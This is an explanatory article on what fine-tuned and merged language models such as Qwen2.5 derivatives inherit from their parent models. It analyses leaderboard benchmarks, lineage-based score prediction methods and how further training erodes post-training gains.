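# What fine-tuned and merged language models inherit from their parent models

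## How derivative models are made and how their abilities are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Training a model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so most developers start from weights that someone else has published. Some train the existing model further, and others average the weights of several models. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) gathered models from a public leaderboard for *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, and about 60% of them were made in one of these two ways. A starting model is called a parent, the new model is its child or derivative, and the record of which model came from which is the lineage.

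Well-known parent models usually come with published test results, but the models derived from them often don't. Whether the parent's results still hold for a derived model depends on how the extra training or merging changed it.

### From text predictor to assistant

Qwen2.5-7B is a model with about 7 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen Team. Its first stage of training, pretraining, used 18 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Qwen Team, 2024, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*). Pretraining adjusts the weights to make each token in a document more probable given the tokens before it. For a document with tokens d₁, d₂ and so on, it minimises the sum of −log P(dₜ | d₁ … dₜ₋₁) over all positions t. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both are plausible text.

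Post-training is the set of steps that turn a base model into a usable assistant or reasoner. For Qwen2.5, it began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The team used over a million examples and went through them twice. To teach instruction following, the team had language models write instructions along with code to check whether a response obeys them, and kept only the responses that passed. The standard test of instruction following also uses a program to check responses.

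The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a good answer more probable relative to a bad answer to the same prompt. They gave the fine-tuned model prompts in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following, and ran its answers through their quality checks. They then paired answers that passed with answers that failed, producing about 150,000 pairs.

The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For this step, Qwen2.5 used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers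 it for those with a negative one. Suppose the rewards were 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and two of the eight answers were right. The mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer would get an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The result is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pretraining text already included specialised collections of mathematics and code, as well as synthetic text that an earlier Instruct model had written, so some skills that appear to come from post-training may have begun in pretraining.

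### Specialists, reasoning models and merges

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model on a large body of text, usually from one domain. In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe training Qwen2.5 on another 5.5 trillion tokens to make Qwen2.5-Coder. The final mixture was 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics. They included the general text and mathematics to protect the parent's other abilities. When they compared mixtures, the 7B model trained on code alone scored 42.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, compared with 62.9 for the final mixture.

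Even so, the finished Coder base model is somewhat weaker than its parent outside programming. It scores 68.0 on MMLU, while the Qwen Team reports 74.2 for the parent, Qwen2.5-7B. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, it scores 61.6, up from the parent's 57.9.

Qwen2.5-Math was trained the same way, on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the 7B version a score of 55.4 on the MATH test before post-training, against 49.8 for the general base model. SFT on about 2.5 million worked solutions, plus further examples that use a Python interpreter, and then GRPO raised the score to 83.6. The prompting differed before and after post-training, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it, so most of the gain on MATH came from post-training.

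Both specialist models derive from the base model. Despite the shared suffix, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was not built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it never had that model's assistant training to lose. Anyone comparing "parent" and "child" scores has to check the lineage first.

Smaller developers more often start from the Instruct model, because they cannot repeat its post-training. A typical domain fine-tune uses a few thousand documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages with the next-token objective used in pretraining. They also tried LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and thin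 and A is short and wide. At this model's width of 3,584, a square weight matrix holds 12.8 million numbers. The rank-16 correction they used holds about 115,000, under 1% as many.

A reasoning model is trained during post-training to write out a long chain of working before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) made one by applying GRPO directly to a large base model, with rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company then distilled smaller models from its finished reasoning model by training them on that model's output. One of these is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) lists among Qwen2.5's specialised relatives.

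Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning can produce models with different scores from the same parent. In *DeepMath-103K* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B starts at 54.8 on a 500-problem sample of MATH. SFT on one DeepSeek-R1 solution per problem raises the score to 69.2, SFT on three solutions per problem raises it to 74.1, and reinforcement learning raises it to 85.5.

Merging, or souping, combines the weights of existing models without further training. The simplest method is to average each weight across the parents. The parents must have matching architectures, and they normally share an ancestor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct meet both conditions, so anyone with the two files can average them on an ordinary computer. The merged model has two parents, whose scores may differ widely, so anyone measuring whether it stays near "the parent" must choose which parent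 to compare it with.

### Six tests and two ways of marking

Much of the evidence on inheritance comes from six tests, largely because the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran them on thousands of models. The table lists each test, the score expected from blind guessing, and how the leaderboard marks it. The last two columns show the scores that Padmanabhan and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training.

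| Test | What it asks | Guessing | Marking | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey constraints a program can check, such as a word count or a required format | Near 0% | Generated | 57.19 | 80.70 |
| MATH (hardest level) | Solve competition problems that have one exact answer | Near 0% | Generated | 27.42 | 49.85 |
| BBH | Varied puzzles in logic, language and tracking objects | 5% to 50% by task, about 30% overall | Likelihood | 49.47 | 53.69 |
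| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects, with up to ten options | Just over 10% | Likelihood | 42.08 | 42.89 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with four options | 25% | Likelihood | 29.11 | 30.29 |
| MuSR | Long stories that need several deductions, such as murder mysteries | About 35% | Likelihood | 38.10 | 39.81 |

In likelihood scoring, the testing software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer option and counts the question as correct if the right option is the most probable. In generative scoring, the model writes an answer, and a program extracts and marks it. A derivative model that solves a problem but no longer writes its answer in a form the program can extract will lose the point. Likelihood scoring cannot detect this failure because the model doesn't write anything.

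The leaderboard scores IFEval and MATH on the model's written answers. It scores the other four tests, which cover knowledge and other kinds of reasoning, by likelihood. So if a child model's instruction-following score changes while its knowledge score holds steady, the reason might be that only the first ability changed, or it might partly be that the two are scored differently.

The MMLU-Pro scores are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In the table, post-training adds less than one point, but the Qwen Team's figures for the same two models are 45.0 and 56.3, a gain of more than eleven points. The table's gain is probably smaller because it comes from likelihood scoring, whereas developers usually let an assistant reason in writing before it chooses an option. Performance on MMLU-Pro therefore seems to come entirely from pretraining if measured one way, but owes a good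 deal to post-training if measured the other way.

IFEval scores also depend on how they are counted. The Qwen Team reports 71.2 for the Instruct model, crediting a prompt only if the response obeys every constraint in it. The 80.70 in the table equals 673 of the test's 834 constraints, so it is almost certainly the share of individual constraints obeyed. Similarly, MATH can mean the full test or only its hardest level. Comparing a parent's score from one source with a child's from another can therefore show a rise or fall that training did not cause.

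Stable scores on GPQA and MuSR are weak evidence that an ability survived, because the parent may score close to chance on both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores only about five points above chance on each, so a child that had lost everything these tests measure could fall by only about five points on each, compared with fifty on MATH. MuSR also has just 756 questions, so a score near 40 has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

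### Three meanings of "inherit"

Researchers use "inherit" for at least three different findings: the child model's score stays near the parent's, the parent's score predicts how the child will rank among other models, or the child gets the same individual questions right as the parent. They measure the second with a correlation across many parent–child pairs.

An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Take a test of 100 questions and three parents, each with one child.

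| Invented case | Parents' scores | Children's scores | Questions whose mark changed, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| General decline | 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Close race | 60, 61, 62 | 62, 61, 60 | 2, 0, 2 |
| Reshuffle | 40, 60, 80 | 40, 60, 80 | 80, 80, 40 |

In the general decline, the parents' scores predict the children's ranking perfectly, but every child scores 20 points lower than its parent. The parents' scores are therefore a good guide to which model to build on, but a poor guide to whether a child will reach a required minimum score.

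In the close comparison, every child scores within two points of its parent and matches it on at least 98 questions. The ranking still reverses because the parents' scores were too close for their order to mean much.

The reshuffle does not change any scores or ranks. But suppose the parent with 60 points answered the first 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its child answered the last 60 correctly. They share 20 correct answers. The child has lost 40 correct answers (forgetting) and gained 40 others (backward transfer), so its total score is the same as the parent's.

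The change in score from parent to derivative equals the number of questions the derivative newly gets right minus the number it newly gets wrong, so the score cannot move far if few results change. But the score can stay about the same even when many results change, because gains and losses can cancel out. Most published comparisons give only the total scores.

A common view, stated by Tamura and colleagues, is that instruction following changes substantially during fine-tuning or merging, while specialised knowledge and complex reasoning stay closer to the parent. They judged their predictions by correlation because they wanted to rank models rather than recover exact scores. Their evidence therefore doesn't show whether children follow instructions worse than their parents or merely differ more from one another. A competing view is that inheritance depends on whether an ability was learned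 in pretraining or added in post-training, and also on how the tests are scored. The two views often lead to the same predictions, since instruction following is largely a post-training skill. They disagree about mathematics, which is a form of reasoning but, in the Qwen2.5 family, owes much of its score to post-training.

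## What parents' scores predict across thousands of public models

The view that instruction following changes while knowledge and complex reasoning stay close to the parent comes from a forecasting study by Tamura and colleagues at the Japanese company NEC. They wanted to estimate how a fine-tuned or merged model would score before anyone spent money on training or testing it. They collected the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 2,934 models, which record whether each model got each question right, and checked how well the results of related models predicted a model's own.

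The lineage data come from model cards, the description pages that developers write for their models on Hugging Face. A card can name the model a developer fine-tuned or the models they merged, and merging software often leaves a configuration file with the same information.

The data form a grid with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. An untested model has an empty row. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and online shops face it when they recommend products to a customer who has never rated anything. Tamura and colleagues tried two ways of filling the row from the model's relatives.

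### Averaging the relatives' answers

The simpler method, lineage averaging, takes the mean of the relatives' results on each question. If N(u) is the set of close relatives of model u, and z(v,i) is 1 when relative v answered question i correctly and 0 when it did not, the prediction is

ẑ(u,i) = (1/|N(u)|) × Σ z(v,i), summed over all v in N(u).

Suppose someone merges Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and wants to predict the result on four questions.

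| Invented example | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Coder parent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Prediction for the merged model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

Lineage averaging predicts a model's score on a whole test as the mean of its parents' scores, so every fine-tune with the same single parent gets that parent's score. If ten developers fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ten different ways, the method predicts the same score for all ten models. This matters in the Qwen2.5-7B family, where the Instruct model has more recorded links than any other. When the method ranks a group of models correctly, it does so because their parents differed.

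### Learning a profile for each model

The other method, lineage-regularised matrix factorisation, also uses patterns in the rest of the grid. It gives each model u a list of numbers, the vector m(u), and each question i a vector x(i) of the same length. The predicted probability of a right answer is

ẑ(u,i) = σ(m(u) · x(i)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. For a model with the vector (1.0, 0.5) and a question with the vector (2.0, −1.0), the total is 1.5 and the predicted probability is 0.82. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions fit the known results, and models that get similar questions right end up with similar vectors.

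The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, the average over all known results of

−[z log ẑ + (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)].

If the prediction is 0.82, a right answer adds 0.20 to the sum and a wrong answer adds 1.70, so confident mistakes add the most. Another term, weighted by λ(L2), keeps the vectors short so that they don't fit noise in the data.

Lineage enters through a penalty on the distance between related models:

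½ × Σ A(u,v) × ‖m(u) − m(v)‖², summed over all pairs of models.

A(u,v) is 1 if one of the two models came directly from the other, and 0 otherwise. If a parent has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and its child has (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The penalty grows with that distance, so training moves the two vectors closer together. A grandparent's vector also influences the child's, through the parent's. In matrix form the penalty is Tr(MᵀLM), where M holds all the model vectors and L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each model's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two models are linked.

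A similar penalty pulls together questions with similar wording, linking each to the 20 closest. The method minimises the sum of the cross-entropy loss, λ(M) times the lineage penalty, λ(X) times the question penalty, and the term that favours short vectors.

For a model with no test results, the cross-entropy loss contains nothing about it. Only the lineage penalty and the preference for short vectors act on its vector, and the minimum has a simple form. For a model with d relatives, it is

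m(u) = λ(M) × Σ m(v) / (λ(L2) + d × λ(M)), summed over the relatives v.

This is the average of the relatives' vectors, shrunk somewhat towards zero. So for an untested model, both methods average data from its relatives. Lineage averaging uses their results on the question at hand, while matrix factorisation uses profiles fitted to their results on all the tests together.

For comparison, the team included neural collaborative filtering with factors, an existing method. It is a small neural network that receives a model's size, its architecture and whether it is fine-tuned, merged or neither, but not which models it came from.

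### One family and the whole leaderboard

In the first experiment, all the models descended from Qwen2.5-7B. The team fitted the methods on 105 models, tuned the settings on 20, and tested the predictions on nine fine-tuned and nine merged models. The second experiment used models of different architectures and sizes from across the leaderboard, with 2,534 for fitting, 200 for tuning and 200 for testing. Both experiments used a sample of 1,000 questions. The team judged each method by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 if the scores rise together in an exact straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

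Matrix factorisation did best overall, with a correlation of 0.719 in the Qwen family and 0.579 in the mixed set. Lineage averaging reached 0.367 and 0.523, and the neural network 0.460 and 0.256. The team had expected size and architecture to be more useful when models differ in both, so the network's low correlation in the mixed set surprised them. Larger models usually score higher, so a network that uses model size as an input and reaches only 0.256 probably fits the data badly, and outperforming it is weak evidence for the value of lineage.

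The claim about different abilities comes from how lineage averaging performed on individual tests. The table adds an approximate 95% interval to each of Tamura and colleagues' correlations. The intervals use Fisher's transformation, in which the standard error depends only on the number of models tested.

| Lineage averaging | Qwen family (18 models) | Interval | Mixed set (200 models) | Interval |
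|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.175 | −0.32 to 0.59 | 0.373 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| GPQA | 0.433 | −0.04 to 0.75 | 0.480 | 0.37 to 0.58 |
| MuSR | 0.612 | 0.20 to 0.84 | 0.379 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| All six tests | 0.367 | −0.12 to 0.71 | 0.523 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

Tamura and colleagues based their contrast on the family results, using GPQA to test specialised knowledge and MuSR to test complex reasoning.

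Eighteen models are too few to support that contrast. The intervals for IFEval and MuSR overlap widely. If the two true correlations were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in seven. (That figure treats the two correlations as independent, which is only roughly right because they come from the same models.)

The gap between IFEval and MuSR almost disappears in the mixed set, which has eleven times as many test models. Both mixed-set correlations lie inside the corresponding family intervals, so the data are compatible with parents predicting the two tests equally well in both experiments. GPQA still has a somewhat higher correlation than IFEval in the mixed set, but chance could explain the difference.

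Mathematics is the exception, as lineage averaging correlates with MATH scores at 0.592 in the mixed set (interval about 0.49 to 0.68), clearly above both IFEval and MuSR. MATH is therefore much more predictable than instruction following, while MuSR, also a reasoning test, is no more predictable. The MATH result also doesn't fit a simple version of the competing view, under which tests with written answers and large gains from post-training should be hard to predict.

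The mixed-set intervals may be too narrow. Of the 200 test models, 80 were base models or had incomplete lineage records. Lineage averaging needs recorded relatives, so its correlations may be based on fewer than 200 models or may include default predictions for models without any. With 120 models, the interval for IFEval would widen to about 0.21 to 0.52, but the gap between MATH and IFEval would still be larger than chance usually produces.

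### Why a low correlation need not mean a large change

Even an exact correlation would not measure how much training changes an ability. Suppose each child's score is its parent's score plus some change, and the change is unrelated to how good the parent was. Write s(P) for the standard deviation of the parents' scores, which measures how widely they spread, and s(C) for the standard deviation of the changes. The correlation between parents and children is then

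r = s(P) / √(s(P)² + s(C)²).

The correlation r depends only on the ratio of the spread of the changes, s(C), to the spread of the parents' scores, s(P). Solving for that ratio gives s(C)/s(P) = √(1/r² − 1). For IFEval in the Qwen family, r = 0.175 means the changes vary 5.6 times as much as the parents' scores. For MuSR, r = 0.612 means they vary 1.3 times as much.

If the parents' scores had a standard deviation of 1 point on IFEval and 5 points on MuSR, the changes would have a standard deviation of 5.6 points on IFEval and 6.5 on MuSR. MuSR would then have both the higher correlation and the larger changes. These spreads are hypothetical, and the real spread may well be larger on IFEval, since 7-billion-weight models all score close to chance on MuSR. But the correlations alone don't show which test has the larger changes.

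A correlation also does not show any change that all the children share, such as the general decline in the earlier invented example. Finding out whether children usually score higher or lower than their parents requires measuring the score changes directly.

The same formula probably explains the MATH result. In the mixed set, parents range from small base models that solve almost none of the hardest problems to large assistants that solve many. With parents so far apart, children can change a lot and still keep roughly their parents' order. Qwen2.5-7B's own post-training raised its score on the leaderboard's version of MATH by 22 points, so training can change scores on this test substantially even when the correlation is high. IFEval's rise from 0.175 in the family to 0.373 in the mixed set could have a similar cause, because parents from many families and stages of training probably differ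 more in instruction following than parents from one family.

On MuSR, by contrast, noise lowers the correlation, because the test is short and scores near chance differ largely by noise. Matrix factorisation, the best method overall, reaches only 0.208 on MuSR in the family and 0.058 in the mixed set. A weak correlation on such a test could mean that children lose their parents' ability or that the test barely distinguishes the parents.

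### Instruction following was predictable by another method

Within the Qwen family, matrix factorisation predicted IFEval scores with a correlation of 0.702, compared with 0.175 for lineage averaging. Tamura and colleagues took this as further evidence that instruction following changes too much for direct lineage information alone to predict it.

How to interpret the 0.702 depends on which results from the 18 test models the method used, if any. The paper describes prediction for new models as "zero-shot", meaning without any results from them. If the 18 models were predicted this way, their vectors came entirely from their relatives, and those relatives carried useful information about instruction following that was missing from the parents' IFEval results. A random sample of 1,000 leaderboard questions would include only about 25 from IFEval, so the vectors would mostly reflect the other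 tests. A parent's general profile, or the profiles of other models around it, may be a better guide to the child than the parent's own IFEval score.

The paper also says that each model answered all 1,000 sampled questions. If that included the test models, matrix factorisation could have used their own answers while lineage averaging could not, and matrix factorisation's advantage would have little to do with inheritance. The reported correlations are consistent with the test models being either included or excluded, but the two cases have different implications for the claim about instruction following.

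The advantage did not appear in the larger experiment either. In the mixed set, matrix factorisation reached 0.370 on IFEval and lineage averaging reached 0.373. The team suggested that a single set of vectors struggles to represent such varied models. That could be true, but the family result of 0.702 may also have been due to chance, because with 18 test models the interval around it runs from about 0.35 to 0.88.

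All the models in the family have the same size and architecture, so the only useful information the neural network had about a new model was whether it was fine-tuned or merged. With that, it reached 0.506 on MMLU-Pro and 0.493 on BBH, slightly above lineage averaging at 0.472 and 0.412. Eighteen models are too few to show which method is better, but on these two tests, knowing how a developer made the model was about as useful as knowing its parents' scores. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning, which are commonly thought to be inherited.

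### How much the lineage links add

The version of matrix factorisation that uses lineage performs well, but that doesn't show that lineage is the reason. The paper reports gains of 7 to 10 percentage points in correlation over standard matrix factorisation on some tests, but its results tables don't include the standard method. The closest check is an experiment that varied the strength of the lineage penalty.

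AUC measures accuracy on single questions. It is the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. As the penalty's strength λ(M) rose from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, AUC stayed at about 0.62 to 0.63. The penalty on differences between similar questions had a larger effect. AUC was about 0.60 when that penalty was very weak, peaked at 0.62, and dropped to 0.55 when it was strong.

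Tamura and colleagues read the flat result as a sign that lineage is robust guidance that needs little tuning. The result would also be flat if the penalty did almost nothing. At a strength of 10⁻⁹, several hundred parent–child pairs, each as far apart as the pair in the earlier example, would together add less than a millionth to the loss. For a model that already has test results, that is practically the same as no penalty.

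The case is less clear for an untested model. This experiment fixed λ(L2) at 10⁻⁵. The formula then gives the new model 99% of its parent's vector when λ(M) is 10⁻³, but only 0.01% when λ(M) is 10⁻⁹. At the lower value, every prediction for the new model is close to 0.5. The vector still points in the parent's direction, so the ranking of questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly doesn't change. AUC depends only on this ranking, so it could miss the difference. A run with λ(M) set to zero would have been more informative than any of the values tested.

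An earlier paper from the same group, *LLM間と問題間の類似度制約を加えた LLMの性能推定* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025), made a similar comparison between plain matrix factorisation and a version that adds a similarity penalty. It used 1,704 leaderboard models and the same tests apart from IFEval, and measured error in the predicted scores instead of correlation. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points, with 1,000 results per model for fitting.

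| Method | Average score of each untested model | Success rate on each question across untested models | Average score of already tested models on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same average for every case | 9.7 | 28.5 | 10.0 |
| Plain matrix factorisation | 9.8 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| With similarity penalty | 9.7 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| With ideal similarities | 7.3 | 7.1 | 2.5 |

The penalty improved the method's predictions of how hard each question would be for untested models as a group. It did not help predict how well each of those models would do, and those predictions were no better than giving every model the same average score.

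For the bottom row, the team computed the similarities from the models' actual results, which nobody would have in practice, and the error for untested models fell to 7.3 points. They concluded that their practical measure of similarity, based half on lineage and half on general features such as size and architecture, could be improved.

This result does not contradict the correlations in the later study, because the earlier penalty has a different mathematical form and correlation ignores scale. A method that ranked untested models well but predicted scores too close to the middle could have a high correlation and still be off by nearly ten points.

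The last column shows how much a model's own answers improve predictions of its score. Once a model had results on some questions, the error in predicting its average score on other questions was about 3 points, compared with almost 10 for an untested model. With only 30 results per model, the errors were 6.0 points for tested models and 10.1 for untested ones.

### Predictions from few questions

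In the larger study, Tamura and colleagues also varied the number of known results per model from 5 to 1,000. Within the Qwen family, matrix factorisation needed 50 to 100 questions per model to match the other methods' results with 500 or more. In the mixed set, it had a smaller advantage, but kept it at every number of known results. They concluded that a developer who uses lineage information can reliably predict a new model's performance after testing it on 50 to 100 carefully selected questions.

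The experiment varied the number of results for the models used in fitting, and it sampled the questions rather than selecting them carefully. It therefore shows that one can learn useful profiles of existing models from sparse records. It did not measure how much a new model's own 50 or 100 answers would improve its forecast.

Such answers are useful even without lineage data. On 100 random questions, a model whose true score is 50% will usually score within 5 points of that. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, results from this test would correlate with them at about 0.9, higher than any correlation the study reports for its lineage methods. Among close siblings whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation would be about 0.7, roughly the same as for matrix factorisation in the Qwen family. Lineage is most useful before the new model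 exists, when there is nothing to test.

### Every link counts the same

The lineage penalty treats all parent–child links alike, a limitation that the team acknowledged. A LoRA fine-tune on a few thousand documents counts as much as the 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining that produced Qwen2.5-Coder. If a developer merges two models and gives one 90% of the weight, lineage averaging still gives each parent half. The team's earlier paper assigned a fixed strength to each kind of relation, such as 0.8 for fine-tuning and 0.7 for merging, regardless of how much training took place. One alternative is to measure relatedness from behaviour, as *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2025) did when it predicted benchmark scores from the similarity of models' outputs.

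Treating every parent-child link the same also limits what the correlations can show about particular abilities. A low correlation on IFEval could come from a few developers who trained on narrow data and badly damaged instruction following, while light fine-tunes left it intact. It could equally come from developers who taught a base model to follow instructions for the first time, so that the children improved on their parents. The average includes both kinds of child, and telling them apart requires experiments that start from one known parent and change one thing about its training at a time.

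## Why further training pushes a model back towards its base model

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on four post-trained models. They trained each model further on a collection of documents and gave it the same seven tests before and after. The tests were the leaderboard's six and HumanEval, which tests writing short Python functions. They also tested the base models that the four came from, so their results include a score for each ability before post-training, after it, and after the extra training.

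The four models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-8B, a later Qwen model that can reason at length before it answers.

One collection held the 5,000 synthetic news passages. Each describes an invented change to something the models may already know about, and 500 four-option questions test whether a model has learned the changes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially answered 15.5% of them correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the wrong options include facts that are outdated according to the passages. The other collection held 3,226 biomedical documents and came with 209 questions, of which the same model initially answered 70.2% correctly.

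Training used each document once, with the next-token objective. The learning rate, η, sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the simplest kind of training, a step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the error grows fastest. For each model and collection, the team chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the new questions, so the main results describe a developer who tunes only for the new material.

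### What the news passages did to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

Training on the news passages raised the score on the news questions from 15.5 to 40.9. The table shows the results on the seven general tests. The gain is the Instruct score minus the base score. The loss is the Instruct score minus the score after that training, so a negative loss means the score improved.

| Test | Base | Instruct | After news | Gain from post-training | Later loss |
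|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 57.19 | 80.70 | 65.83 | 23.51 | 14.87 |
| HumanEval | 56.10 | 78.66 | 69.51 | 22.56 | 9.15 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 27.42 | 49.85 | 24.47 | 22.43 | 25.38 |
| BBH | 49.47 | 53.69 | 52.25 | 4.22 | 1.44 |
| MuSR | 38.10 | 39.81 | 40.74 | 1.71 | −0.93 |
| GPQA | 29.11 | 30.29 | 28.44 | 1.18 | 1.85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.08 | 42.89 | 38.33 | 0.81 | 4.56 |

The gains average 10.92 points and the losses 8.05. Multiplying each test's differences from these two averages and adding up the seven products gives 520.8. The squared differences add up to 753.3 for the gains and 523.0 for the losses. The correlation between gains and losses is therefore 520.8 / √(753.3 × 523.0), or 0.83.

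Scores fell most on IFEval, MATH and HumanEval, the three tests that post-training had improved most. Of these, MATH and HumanEval don't mainly test instruction following. Scores on BBH, MuSR and GPQA, two of which test reasoning, stayed within two points of the Instruct model's. This pattern fits a distinction between abilities that post-training added late and abilities that were already there. A distinction between instruction following and reasoning fits much less well, because it would group MATH with the tests whose scores changed little.

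Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning moves a post-trained model back towards its pretrained behaviour. This reversion hypothesis holds that abilities learned late in training are fragile, and that scores move towards those of the base model. Both claims predict lower scores on most tests, because the base model did worse on them.

Reversion cannot be the whole explanation even here, because further training also damaged some abilities that came from pretraining. The MATH score ended about three points below the base model's. The MMLU-Pro score fell by 4.56 points after gaining only 0.81 from post-training, and with about 12,000 questions in that test, the drop is too large to be noise.

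### Three more models and the biomedical documents

The next table extends the comparison. The team reported the news correlations. The biomedical correlations come from the same formula and their published scores.

| Model | Correlation, news | Correlation, biomedical | IFEval change, news / biomedical | MATH change, news / biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.71 | −14.9 / −5.5 | −25.4 / −14.8 |
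| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.12 | −17.1 / 0.0 | −6.2 / −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.80 | −8.3 / −1.8 | −13.4 / −7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.19 | −10.0 / +2.4 | −7.8 / +1.1 |

Llama reverted only partly. Post-training had raised its IFEval score from 15.6 to 85.3, and further training on the news passages lowered it by 17 points, so it still followed instructions far better than its base model.

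Qwen3-8B is a rare case where movement towards the base model can be distinguished from a general decline in ability, because its base model scored higher than the post-trained model on some tests. On BBH, the base model scored 56.5 and the post-trained model 47.4. After fine-tuning on the news passages, the post-trained model scored 53.9, which closed more than two-thirds of the gap. Its BBH score also rose in all nine other fine-tuning runs, which covered five training methods and both collections. A general decline in ability would not raise the score, so these results are the best evidence for movement towards the base model.

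MMLU-Pro fits this pattern less well. The base model scored 47.4 and the post-trained model 34.7, but ordinary training on news lowered the score to 26.9, further from the base. On the biomedical documents, all five methods raised it. In those biomedical runs, IFEval also rose above its post-trained score and away from its base score, while BBH moved towards its base score, which would not happen if a single pull acted on the whole model.

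It is also unclear whether Qwen3-8B's base model was really better at these two tests. The team switched off the model's long reasoning for BBH and MMLU-Pro because, with it on, the MMLU-Pro score dropped to 11.3, about the level of guessing. A model that solves 80% of the hardest MATH problems presumably knows more than that, so the marking was a poor fit for its answers. The BBH score may have risen because the model returned to a style of answering that suits the test, with little change in how well it reasons.

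The biomedical runs did much less harm, and for two models the correlation nearly vanished. Noise can easily hide a pattern when losses are only a few points. But Llama's IFEval score is hard to explain as noise, because it did not fall at all even though it had gained more from post-training than any other score in the study.

Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the milder damage to the models' greater prior knowledge of biomedicine. But the biomedical training also used a third fewer documents and, for three of the four models, a lower learning rate (a quarter of the news rate for Llama). Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the same learning rate in both cases, yet it lost only 1.8 points on IFEval after the biomedical training, compared with 8.3 after the news training. The content of the documents, their number, or both must therefore matter as well as the rate.

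### How far to trust the correlation

Gain and loss both contain the Instruct score, so there would be some correlation between them even without reversion. If the base score B, the Instruct score I and the fine-tuned score F varied independently across tests, with the same variance v, then the gain I − B and the loss I − F would each have variance 2v. Their covariance would be v, because they share I, so their correlation would be v / 2v = 0.5.

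One way around this is to compare tests where the Instruct model started with similar scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.9 on MATH and 53.7 on BBH, while its base model scored 27.4 and 49.5. After training on the news passages, the Instruct model scored 24.5 and 52.3. The base model's scores helped predict these results even though the starting scores were close.

A partial correlation does the same for all seven tests at once by removing whatever the Instruct score can predict. The partial correlation between base and fine-tuned scores is 0.92 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 0.96 for both Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but only 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. The shared score therefore does not explain the pattern in the three older models, but it could explain most of Qwen3-8B's 0.56.

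Seven tests are still few, and they form two groups. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three tests gained 22 to 24 points and four gained less than 5. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between these groups. The three tests with large gains lost 9, 15 and 25 points, so among late abilities the size of the gain is a poor guide to the size of the loss. If losses were distributed randomly across the tests, these three would have the three largest losses one time in 35. They did have the three largest losses in each of the three older models, but those models had similar training, so they are not independent trials.

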